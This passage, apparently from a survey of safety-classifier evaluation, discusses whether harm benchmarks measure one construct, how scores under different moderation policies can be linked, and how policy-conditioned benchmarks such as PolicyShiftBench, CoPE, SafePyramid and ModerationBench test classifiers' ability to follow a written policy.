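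The second test checked whether a model's developer affected its results on particular items. If the score measures only one ability, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with equal ability should have the same chance of passing any item. The researchers matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models by overall score and found 13 items where the chances differed. When they matched models separately for direct requests, context and copyright, only one such item remained. This suggests that combining different abilities into one score created most of the apparent differences between developers. The evidence is weaker than that from the first test because the groups were small, models from one developer are closely related, and matching within a type of item can hide real differences between developers.

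The same methods can be used to study safety classifiers, but the numerical results don't apply to them. A classifier judges a request for song lyrics without having to recite them, so memorization should matter less. HarmBench would be a poor choice for repeating the study, because Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen-7B score almost perfectly on its prompts, which leaves too little variation to analyze.

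One objection to treating harmfulness as several qualities is that nobody knows how many there are. Assuming three abilities predicted HarmBench results about as well as assuming seven, and a builder could always divide a category further. A total score can also be useful without measuring one thing. For example, an average of mathematics and history grades helps a university choose students, even though the two grades reflect different skills. A total's usefulness depends on whether its weights suit the user.

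### Compliance with a stated policy

A third view is that a benchmark can measure only how well classifiers comply with a particular policy. Policies may be good or bad, but comparing them is a matter for ethics and politics. On this view, two classifiers are comparable only when both are built to follow the same policy.

This resembles a traditional view in education. Moses quotes E. F. Lindquist, who wrote in 1953 that a test's objective is "handed down" by the people society has made responsible for education. The test builder's job is to apply their definition as exactly as possible, not to discover what students ought to learn. This view usefully keeps disputes about values out of the mathematics. If a school and a publisher disagree about battle scenes, they can argue about the rule instead of F1 scores.

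Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, apply similar limits to scores from SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing chatbots. One language model questions the chatbot and another grades the conversation. They state that the scores hold only for a fixed set of scenarios, grading rules, questioner, grader and settings, and that scores from different instruments "are not directly comparable". In their tests, the chatbot affected the score most, but the choice of questioner and the choice of grader each had about half as much effect. They also say that passing their checks does not prove that a score reflects safety in real use.

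Cronbach and Meehl raised the main objection to defining a quality by one procedure for measuring it. A counsellor has to predict people's behaviour in situations no test has covered, so she needs a general concept such as anxiety. Similarly, a platform will meet new kinds of content and revise its rules. A score that describes only compliance with one policy does not show how well a classifier will work after the revision.

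A safety score may measure a general skill at following written policies. This is plausible for policy-steerable classifiers, but the skill is also a construct, so testers would need to show that it carries over from one policy to another. There is less reason to expect it in fixed-policy classifiers. Until testers have shown this, it is safest to interpret a score as measuring compliance with a named policy, because that interpretation requires the fewest assumptions.

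### When two scores are interchangeable

Educational testers often have to compare scores from different tests. Equating is a way of adjusting scores from two versions of the same test so that either score can replace the other. Moses lists six requirements, which benchmarks with different policies mostly fail:

| Requirement for equating | Two benchmarks with different policies |
|---|---|
| The tests measure the same construct | Fails if each policy prohibits things the other allows |
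| The testing conditions are the same | Often fails, for example if only one includes the prompt when asking about a reply |
| The scores are equally and highly reliable | Doubtful if the numbers of items or annotators differ |
| Test takers have no reason to prefer either test | Fails, because a developer would prefer the benchmark closest to its own policy |
| The same conversion works for every group of test takers | Fails if classifiers trained on different policies need different conversions |
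| Converting a score and then converting it back gives the original | A tester can meet this by choosing a suitable formula |

Real exams never meet these requirements perfectly, and some critics call the requirements vague or impossible. A more serious problem is that equating preserves the order of scores, so it cannot work when two benchmarks rank the same classifiers in opposite orders, as OpenAI's test set and Aegis do with ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

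Scores that fail these requirements can still be linked in weaker ways. American universities use tables that match scores on two admissions exams, the ACT and the SAT, based on students who took both. In one such table, mathematics made up 25 percent of the combined ACT score and 50 percent of the SAT score, so the right conversion differed between men and women and between racial and ethnic groups. Two safety benchmarks with different shares of insults would have the same problem. Llama Guard, which has no category for insults, would lose more points on the benchmark with more insults, so a conversion based on other classifiers would be wrong for it.

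One way to link scores is to match the averages and spreads of two tests:

matched Y = mean of Y + (spread of Y / spread of X) × (X − mean of X)

Another is to predict one score from the other, which adds the correlation between them:

predicted Y = mean of Y + correlation × (spread of Y / spread of X) × (X − mean of X)

Suppose classifiers' F1 scores average 0.70 on benchmark X, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.60 on benchmark Y, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. A score of 0.80 on X matches 0.80 on Y, because each is one standard deviation above average. The predicted score on Y is only 0.70, because a correlation of 0.5 puts the prediction half a standard deviation above average. Predicting back from 0.70 on Y gives 0.73 on X rather than 0.80. Equating must give the same pairs of scores in both directions, so prediction cannot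 replace it.

Both methods are easier to use with classifiers than with students, since a tester can run every available classifier on both benchmarks. But there may be only a few dozen classifiers, and many come from the same few developers.

If two policies differ only in strictness, their benchmarks resemble exams for different school years, which cover similar material at different levels of difficulty. Testers can put such exams on a common scale to track pupils' progress, but Moses notes that even then the scores are not interchangeable.

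### A study that could decide between the three views

To find out which view fits safety classifiers, researchers could have separate groups of annotators label the same texts under several written policies. The policies should differ in what they prohibit as well as in how strict they are. Some annotators should label the same texts twice, so that the researchers can estimate how many differences in the labels are careless mistakes.

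The researchers could first use the labels alone to test whether the policies divide a single scale at different points. Three policies can label a text "safe" or "unsafe" in eight patterns. If the policies share one scale, only four should appear: all three policies allow the text, only the strictest prohibits it, the two strictest prohibit it, or all three do. With *k* policies, *k* + 1 of the 2^*k* possible patterns fit a single scale. The researchers could count the texts with other patterns and compare that count with the number expected from labeling errors.

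They would then run many classifiers on the same texts and test for a common factor, an unseen quantity that explains why different measures rise and fall together. Each text would be one case, and the measures would be the classifiers' scores and the share of annotators who chose "unsafe" under each policy. Cronbach and Meehl recommend treating measures equally when none is a better choice of standard than the others. This design also avoids the problem of having few classifiers, because it can use thousands of texts.

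| View | Expected labels | Expected factors |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | Almost all patterns fit one scale | One factor predicts new results about as well as several |
| Several qualities | Patterns fit a scale within each kind of harm, but not across kinds | Separate factors for kinds of harm appear under every policy |
| Compliance only | Many patterns fail to fit even within one kind of harm | Factors follow differences between policies more than kinds of harm |

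The choice of texts could decide the result. If half were recipes and half were bomb instructions, almost every measure would separate the two, and one factor would seem to explain all the scores. The researchers should therefore repeat the analysis using only texts that at least one policy prohibits.

Testers should also check whether the annotators' labels alone show a common factor. Many developers train classifiers on the same datasets or on labels from the same language models, so their products could share a factor that has little to do with harm. A single scale may also fit some kinds of harm but not others. For example, it might fit threats, while rules about sexual content might divide by whether they concern consent, age or explicitness. Testers could then compare classifiers' rankings of threats across policies, but would need a separate comparison under each policy for sexual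 content.

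## How to build a test that supplies the policy

To find out which classifier best applies a common policy, a tester has to supply that policy. Policy-conditioned evaluation does this by giving every classifier a written policy along with each item, so the right answer depends on both. A tester can build such an evaluation in five steps:

1. Write several policies for the same harm.
2. Label the same items under every policy.
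3. Keep some items and some policies out of the training data, so that a classifier cannot have memorized either.
4. Give each classifier the policy with the item, in the prompt format its maker recommends.
5. Calculate a score for each policy before combining any of them.

If the policies differ only in strictness, as in FlexBench by Ding and colleagues, a classifier can pass the test by using one severity score and a threshold for each policy, without reading any rules.

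### One image under three policies

PolicyShiftBench, the image benchmark from *PolicyShiftGuard*, has three privacy policies. The policy for a social media app prohibits identity documents, bank cards, and written phone numbers or addresses, but allows faces and license plates. The policy for a street map also prohibits recognizable faces and license plates. The policy for a bank's identity check allows only images of identity documents and bank cards, because nothing else is valid input.

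Applied to a selfie and a photo of a passport, the three policies give these answers:

| Policy | Selfie | Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Social media app | Safe | Unsafe |
| Street map | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Identity check | Unsafe | Safe |

A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer for the selfie under all three policies. It is right under two of them if it flags the selfie and under one if it lets the selfie pass. Changing the threshold for each policy would not make the classifier right under all three, because the app's policy and the identity check require opposite rankings of the two images.

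### Testing the wording

If a policy is vague, a classifier can do well by guessing what most people consider harmful. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this when they built CoPE, a policy-steerable classifier with 9 billion parameters from the company Zentropi. They trained it on the same texts under policies that contradict one another, so that only a model that used the policy could learn the right answers. This required policies clear enough to give one answer per text, and they tested the wording as follows:

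1. They wrote a policy by hand.
2. They had a language model rewrite it in different words with the same meaning, then tidied the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labelled the same texts under both versions.
4. They reviewed the texts that received different labels and kept the label that was more faithful to the policy.
5. They revised the policy to settle such cases and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

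F1 here measures the overlap between two sets of flags. If SafetyKit flags 200 of 1,000 texts under each version, an F1 of 0.9 means 180 texts are in both sets. Another 40 texts, or 4 percent of the total, are flagged under only one version, so their label depends on the wording. People then corrected the remaining disagreements by hand.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also describe the 0.9 requirement as agreement among human raters, but their procedure measures how consistently one tool, SafetyKit, labels texts under two wordings of the policy. If SafetyKit misread both versions the same way, the labels would match and nobody would review the text. A stronger test would have several people apply the final policy independently.

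Their policies also leave out anything that depends on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This makes agreement easier to reach, but it excludes defamation and many real rules about intent.

### Labelling items under several policies

For each of seven harms, Chakrabarti and colleagues started with a moderately strict policy and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict. For some harms they also made three to five smaller changes to each of these policies, such as removing one protected group from a hate policy. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies per harm. SafetyKit relabelled the same texts under the new policies, and people reviewed the differences.

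PolicyShiftBench makes relabelling cheaper by recording what an image shows separately from what a policy prohibits. Three models answer 53 factual questions about each image, such as whether it contains a readable license plate, and the majority answer counts. A program then applies each policy as a logical rule. For the street map, the rule is:

unsafe = face OR license plate OR identity document or bank card OR phone number or address

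The builder can add a policy just by writing another rule, as long as the rule uses facts already recorded. All three models agreed on 97.5 percent of the answers, but they could share mistakes, and one wrong answer about a license plate affects every policy that mentions license plates.

The finished benchmark has 28 policies and 2,000 questions about 265 images. Each question supplies seven policies, one for each category, such as nudity, violence or privacy. An image is unsafe if it breaks any of them.

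The developers checked the labels in two ways. In the first check, reviewers saw the image and the policies but not the label, and they agreed with the label 88 percent of the time in one half of the benchmark and 90 percent in the other. In a separate audit, reviewers also saw the label and judged 95 percent of the labels reasonable in both halves. Disagreements in the first check include reviewers' mistakes as well as bad labels, while the audit may overstate the labels' accuracy because seeing an answer can make it look right. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of about 95 percent.

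*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEditBench, a benchmark of 62 pairs of images that people labeled under five policies. One image in each pair is harmful by ordinary standards. The other is a copy in which an image generator has changed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, so a classifier has to notice that detail rather than judge by the general scene.

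Google's Gemini model wrote the policies, which range from L1, under which every image in the benchmark is safe, to L5, under which 59 percent are unsafe. L5 prohibits even a kiss. Such odd rules are useful in a test because a classifier cannot infer them from common opinion.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test built by writing policies for chatbots and then creating conversations that follow or break them. Its 543 test conversations come with policies that have a median of ten rules and a maximum of 91. Many rules concern business rather than harm, such as "Do not give discounts". Others deliberately depart from ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing anatomical terms in a medical setting.

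DynaBench does not systematically put the same conversation under opposing policies, so it cannot show as directly whether a classifier changes its answer when the policy changes. Several annotators also checked its labels, but on only 25 test conversations. They agreed with one another on all 25 and with the labels on 24 (96 percent). With so few conversations, the true label error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 percent.

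### Holding out policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy variants randomly held out of training. The held-out variants covered the same seven harms in the same format as the training variants. A good score therefore shows that CoPE can apply a new version of a familiar kind of policy, such as a hate policy stricter than one it has seen and looser than another. The score doesn't measure how CoPE would handle a policy on a different harm, such as gambling. DynaBench is more demanding in this respect because none of its test rules appear in the training set.

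Results on PolicyShiftBench show how much held-out policies can matter. Half of the questions use 16 policies that also appear in the training data for PolicyShiftGuard, the classifier built alongside the benchmark, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Familiar policies | Held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (3 billion parameters) | 86.6 | 61.1 |
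| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 86.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 |
| Human reviewers | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Both versions of PolicyShiftGuard come close to the human reviewers on familiar policies but fall well behind them on held-out policies. On the held-out policies, both versions also trail Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that the developers did not train on either set.

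The identity check was one of the held-out policies, and it caused the worst failure. On the 150 privacy questions with held-out policies, the larger PolicyShiftGuard was right only 15 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent on privacy questions with familiar policies. Gemini 3 Flash was right 92 percent of the time. All four privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training data prohibit identity documents, so it had probably learned that rule too firmly to apply a policy that prohibits everything except those documents.

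Piao and colleagues studied the same problem by training a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one policy at a time. The table gives accuracy for L1, because F1 is meaningless when no image is unsafe, and F1 for the other policies, multiplied by 100.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Labels under L1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
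| Labels under L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

They conclude that training on an extreme policy makes a model fail on the others. The L1 result is dramatic, but if the training labels were all "safe" too, the model had only one answer to learn. When they trained on L1 with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, the scores hardly differed from the untrained model's.

The result for L5 is much weaker evidence. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy on L1 fell by 7 points, or about eight images, and F1 on L2 fell by 1 point, though Piao and colleagues describe both drops as severe. The scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. Training on L5 mainly taught the model L5 and had little effect on the rest.

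### Classifiers that cannot take in the policy

Giving every classifier the same policy is fair only if all of them can use it. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested fixed-policy classifiers only on policies that fell within their categories. For example, they left Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma out of the results for uncivil language because neither has a matching category. They had calculated those scores, but the scores were so poor that publishing them seemed unfair.

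This keeps a missing category from being mistaken for poor performance, but the classifier's policy can still differ from the test's. Llama Guard 3 has a hate category, yet it cannot be expected to follow a variant of the hate policy that protects an unusual list of groups. On sexual content, it had a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 43 percent, which is what a classifier with a narrower policy than the test's would produce.

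The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for hate speech. Zentropi built one of the two test sets. The other, Ethos, is an outside dataset of online comments with published labelling guidelines.

| Classifier | Zentropi's test set | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 84 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 80 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 74 | 83 |

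CoPE's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 17 points to 1. This could mean that CoPE has an advantage on its developers' own test, because the same process produced the test labels and its training labels. But CoPE should also lead by more on a test that changes the policy, because its developers trained it to follow such changes. Ethos has one fixed definition of hate speech, which happens to suit Llama Guard 3 well. To separate these explanations, an outside group would have to write several new policies and label texts under them.

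Zentropi has since released a successor, *CoPE-B-A4B*, built on a larger base model. According to its model card, it follows policies substantially better, so the scores above may understate the performance of the company's current classifier.

Hoover and colleagues gave fixed-policy classifiers the written rules wherever the format allowed. For Llama Guard 3, they added a category called "Policy Violations" and explained that breaking any of the listed rules counts as unsafe. Its F1 was 13.1, compared with 73.1 for the largest version of DynaGuard, the classifier they had trained on similar data. Llama Guard 3 can read custom categories, but Meta did not train it to check whether a reply has more than three sentences. The score is useful to a company with rules like that, but it is weak evidence of how well Llama Guard 3 detects hate.

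A policy-steerable classifier is not always the better choice, even for someone with unusual rules. OpenAI says in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels for a particular policy can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy's text.

### Averages and worst results

A tester who has a score for each policy can report them all, average them, or give the worst one. These choices can favor different classifiers, as in this invented example:

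| Classifier | F1, lenient policy | F1, moderate policy | F1, strict policy | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| U | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

T has the higher average, but U's worst score is better. A platform that expects to rewrite its rules might prefer U, while one with a settled strict policy should choose T and can ignore the other columns. Publishing a separate score for each policy lets both platforms decide. The results tables for CoPE combine all the policies for a harm into one score, so they could hide a policy on which CoPE does badly.

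F1 is often worst under the most lenient policy, where the base rate is lowest. On SafeEditBench, the highest F1 among 11 models under L2 was 23.

A model that barely responds to the policy can also get a misleadingly good average. GLM-4V-9B flagged every image under L1, where all of them are safe, yet its published overall score on SafeEditBench is 41.2, higher than QwenGuard-7B's 32.8. The overall scores also do not equal the averages of the scores for each policy, which for GLM-4V-9B is 36.7. For both reasons, the scores for each policy are a safer guide than the overall score.

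### Scoring changes of policy

PolicyShiftBench has a measure that gives no credit for ignoring the policy, the Policy Shift Score. It takes all pairs of questions that share an image and a harm category but have opposite labels, and counts a pair as correct only if the classifier answers both questions correctly:

score for one image and category = correct pairs / all pairs with opposite labels

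The final score is the average over all such images and categories. A classifier that never changes its answer scores 0. One that answers at random scores about 25 percent, because it has a 50 percent chance of getting each of the two questions right.

The table compares this score with F1, averaged over the familiar and held-out halves of the benchmark.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
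| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores, but GPT-5.4 handles far more policy changes correctly. F1 doesn't capture this difference because a model can get an F1 of 67 on this balanced test by flagging everything.

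The Policy Shift Score covers the seven categories unevenly. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which hardly ever flags anything, answered every question about brands and about text in images correctly in the half with familiar policies. Nearly all of those questions must therefore be labeled "safe", so they can supply few pairs with opposite labels. The score is also sensitive to labeling errors. If 5 percent of labels were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would get only about 90 percent of pairs right, because both labels in a pair have to be correct.

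### Exact match over several policies

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In an internal test, OpenAI gave both models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's answers matched the labels for every policy.

The larger classifier got 46.3 percent of items right and the smaller one 43.6 percent. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking got 43.2 percent, and gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI developed the larger classifier from, got 32.5 percent.

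These figures look low because one mistake spoils the whole item. Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time under each policy and its mistakes are independent. With seven policies, the chance that all its answers are right is:

0.90⁷ = 0.48

OpenAI does not say how many policies came with each item, so nobody outside the company can work out the accuracy per policy. The table shows what that accuracy would be for different numbers of policies if mistakes were independent.

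| Policies per item | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (46.3% exact match) | gpt-oss-120b (32.5% exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.4% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| 20 | 96.2% | 94.5% |

With ten policies, the gap of 14 points between the two models would reflect a difference of only 3 points per policy.

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on difficult items, which raises the exact-match score for a given accuracy. With five policies and 90 percent accuracy under each, exact match could range from 50 percent, if no item had more than one mistake, to 90 percent, if the classifier got the same items wrong under every policy. The accuracy per policy could therefore be lower than the table shows.

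On two public test sets, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. These scores are not directly comparable with the 46.3 percent figure, because the items and the measure differ. OpenAI also supplied its own policies or a short prompt adapted from them, so the scores depend partly on how well those policies fit the test sets' labels.

Exact match suits a platform that needs to know every rule a post breaks, for example to tell the author. It is too strict for one that removes a post after any violation. If a post breaks rules against both threats and hate, and the classifier detects only the threat, the platform still correctly removes the post, but exact match counts the item as wrong. The score also does not show whether a model's mistakes are misses or false alarms, or which policies cause them.

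### Taking rules away

A tester can also check whether a classifier uses a policy by removing some or all of it. *LPG* (2026) tried this with DynaGuard-8B and with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, running Qwen3-4B both with and without written reasoning. Removing the whole policy lowered F1 to below 6 percent in all three cases because the models labeled almost everything safe.

A harder test removes only the rules that an item breaks. The model still has the other rules to apply, but the right answer changes from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B gave the new answer in 64 percent of cases, or 82 percent with written reasoning, while DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36 percent. DynaGuard-8B may have been reacting to content that resembled violations from its training instead of checking the remaining rules.

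A model that calls most things safe will do well on this test whether or not it uses the policy. Qwen3-4B without written reasoning had an F1 of only 27 percent with the full policy, so part of its apparent advantage may come from flagging too little. A tester should therefore count only the items the model correctly flagged before the rule was removed.

Shuffling a policy should not change any answers, because the policy still prohibits the same things. On another test in *LPG*, shuffling lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent, while Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77 percent. Using a single order rather than shuffled policies would have ranked DynaGuard-8B first instead of second.

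## How well classifiers follow a policy they are given

In most tests from 2026, general-purpose models apply a written policy better than specialized safety classifiers do. The main exceptions are tests that a classifier's own developers built. Even the best models make many mistakes when a policy is long, has rules that affect one another, or uses new concepts.

### Three levels of difficulty

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies. The task is to list every rule that the chatbot broke. In one conversation, the founder of a startup wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The three policies differ in difficulty:

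- **Single rules.** Each rule applies independently. The founder's conversation comes with 17 rules, of which the chatbot breaks six. Others merely concern the same topic, such as a ban on explaining how to re-identify anonymized recordings, which the chatbot never does.
- **Linked rules.** The policy adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn allowed behavior into a violation.
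- **New concepts.** The policy has the same structure, but its rules use fictional concepts that the text defines. Knowledge of ordinary safety rules no longer helps.

The researchers tested ten general-purpose models and five policy-steerable classifiers. Only the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard could return a list of broken rules, so the researchers also ran a version of the test that asks about one rule at a time. The table shows the percentage of the time that two of the models got the list exactly right.

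| Level | Average rules per policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 16 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Linked rules | 29 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
| New concepts | 33 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

With the whole policy, the ten general-purpose models scored 39 to 58 percent on single rules, 19 to 35 percent on linked rules, and 4 to 14 percent on new concepts. The other three classifiers did badly even with one rule at a time. The best of them, FlexGuard, scored 27 percent on single rules and 6 percent on linked ones.

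Longer policies lower these scores even if a classifier handles each rule equally well, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5.5 would judge each rule correctly about 96 percent of the time on both single and linked rules, and 94 percent on new concepts. Its drop from 54.0 to 35.3 percent may therefore come mostly from the extra rules. The same calculation gives gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 94 percent on single rules, 87 percent on linked rules and 83 percent on new concepts, so it does seem to handle linked rules worse than single ones. These are rough estimates, since some of the added rules may be easy to leave off the list.

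gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did far better on linked rules when it was asked about one rule at a time. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that smaller classifiers have more trouble combining the rules of a long policy than understanding each rule. But the researchers also organized the relevant context for each rule in advance, so the classifier didn't have to find it, and the gain could come from either change. The method also needs a separate call for every rule, up to 39 per conversation, and it made GPT-5.5 slightly worse on single rules.

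On single rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes made mistakes by matching keywords without checking who said what. For example, it could treat a claim the chatbot quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. On linked rules, models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

The labels limit how much these scores can show. Three language models voted on whether each rule was broken, and experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels they reviewed. If even 2 percent of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect classifier would match every label in only about half of the cases with new concepts. There is no human score for comparison. A different model wrote the policies at each level, so some of the differences between levels could come from the writing.

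### One text under three criteria

Models can also misapply a single short rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on the same texts under three criteria. Under the appearance criterion, a text is unsafe if offensive language is prominent in it. Under the intention criterion, it is unsafe if the author supports or urges harm. Under the demonstration criterion, it is unsafe if it contains usable instructions or details that a reader could imitate.

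The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B classified it as unsafe under both.

Labeling thousands of texts by hand under each criterion would have been expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 score every text from 0 to 10 on six features. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For the intention criterion, the formula is:

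unsafe if harmful topic > 3 and support > 3 and support − neutrality > 2

Five people independently labeled 200 of the texts. Their majority answers matched the formulas' labels 82 percent of the time for appearance, 84 percent for intention and 98 percent for demonstration.

The hardest cases were texts with different labels for intention and demonstration. The models got both answers right for only 6 to 17 percent of these texts on ToxicChat, and for 22 to 53 percent on the other three datasets. Random guessing would give 25 percent, and giving the same answer for both criteria would give 0. The low scores suggest that the models often made one overall judgment of harm and used it for both criteria.

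The ToxicChat figures should be read with some caution. The published accuracies imply that about half of ToxicChat's messages have different labels for appearance and intention, so at least that many must be unsafe under one of the two. This share is surprisingly high for ordinary messages to a chatbot, and the formulas may be too strict for this dataset.

### Bluesky posts under Bluesky's policy

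Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on real posts. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000:

- random posts
- posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful
- posts that resemble those but that Bluesky had left alone
- posts from verified organizations, which the researchers expected to be safe

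Two of the researchers labeled every post under Bluesky's definitions, with a kappa of 0.813, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

The models received up to three parts of Bluesky's policy: the label definitions (242 words), the community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation (1,574 words), and detailed rules about what each label covers (1,198 words). On random posts, the detailed rules improved every model, roughly halving the share of posts flagged and raising F1 by up to 25 percent. The community guidelines helped less consistently. With all three parts, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

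The posts that Bluesky had already labeled are much less useful for comparing models. The researchers judged 84 percent of them unsafe, so flagging every one would give an F1 of 0.91. The four leading models all scored 0.92.

Majumdar and colleagues also compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model they describe as its base. They ran Llama Guard 4 once with Meta's policy and once with Bluesky's. Both runs used the same reference labels, which follow Bluesky's policy.

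| Model | Policy supplied | Random posts flagged | F1, random posts | F1, similar posts that Bluesky left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's | 11.5% | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Giving Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's policy improved its performance but closed only a third of its gap with Llama 4 Scout on random posts. It still marked many insults and nude images as safe, although Bluesky's policy explicitly covers them. This is consistent with Llama Guard 4 still applying much of the policy it learned in training. However, Llama 4 Scout is a much larger model, and Meta built Llama Guard 4 for conversations with chatbots, so its training policy may not explain the whole gap.

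The scores on the random group depend on very few posts. The researchers report that 2.7 percent of these posts, or 27, are unsafe, but the published recall figures fit a count of 24. If 24 is correct, Llama Guard 4 caught 10 with Meta's policy and 12 with Bluesky's, while Llama 4 Scout caught 20. The annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally called unsafe, so a few different decisions could change every score in this group. The gap between the two models is more reliable, because it also appears among the similar posts that Bluesky took no action on, about 350 of which are unsafe.

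### How much depends on the policy's wording

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, kept the model fixed and changed only the policy text. They built a system that starts with a one-sentence definition of a harm, searches the web, and turns what it finds into a list of rules. They gave different policies to two small general-purpose models and scored the models on OpenAI's moderation test set. The table shows F1 averaged over five harms, and F1 for hate alone.

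| Policy text | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, hate | Qwen2.5 7B, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definition | 0.752 | 0.810 | 0.757 | 0.817 |
| Policy written by OpenAI's Deep Research | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Policy written by the researchers' system | 0.792 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.811 |

On average, the best policy text added 4 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen. The gap between the two models was 6 points when both had the one-sentence definition, so the wording mattered almost as much as the choice of model. On the same hate labels, Qwen led by 6 points with the one-sentence definition, but Llama led by 3.5 with the policy from Deep Research.

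Better scores do not mean that every added rule is sensible. One rule in the researchers' system is that sexual messages often use "I" and "me" less than other messages. The system took this rule from a student newspaper's report on sex offenders.

Wording can matter much more when a company's rules are unusual. In a second test, on advertisements from the company Taboola, the researchers replaced one section of an expert-written policy at a time. For financial claims, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.500 without the section, 0.553 with a one-sentence version, 0.597 with the web-based version and 0.833 with the experts' version. For misleading ads, all four scores were between 0.70 and 0.74. Wu and colleagues explain that the financial rules depend on the company's own compliance language, which a web search cannot easily find.

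A low score can therefore be due to the policy text as much as to the model. If each developer writes the prompt for its own classifier, a comparison also measures how well the developers write prompts.

### Tests from a classifier's own developers

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) present a 3-billion-parameter classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about a text or image, such as whether it describes deliberate physical harm. To test how well it adapts, they had language models write pairs of texts on neighboring harms, such as an assault and a kidnapping. The question is the same for both texts, but only one should get a "yes", so a classifier that flags anything harmful would get the other wrong.

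Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before answering. The developers used different categories and language models for the test and the training data, but much of the training data, like the test, consists of texts paired with questions about similar harms. Adding this kind of data raised F1 on a separate validation set from 61.1 to 84.4 percent. The test is therefore good evidence that Shieldstral can tell similar harms apart, but weaker evidence that it can apply a full policy with exceptions.

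Shieldstral did much worse on ModerationBench, which an outside team built. It caught 23 of the 24 unsafe random posts but flagged 34 percent of all random posts, for an F1 of 0.13. The setup may have contributed, because Majumdar and colleagues asked ten questions about each post and flagged it if any answer scored above 0.5. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 4 percent per question would flag about a third of safe posts. A higher threshold might have helped.

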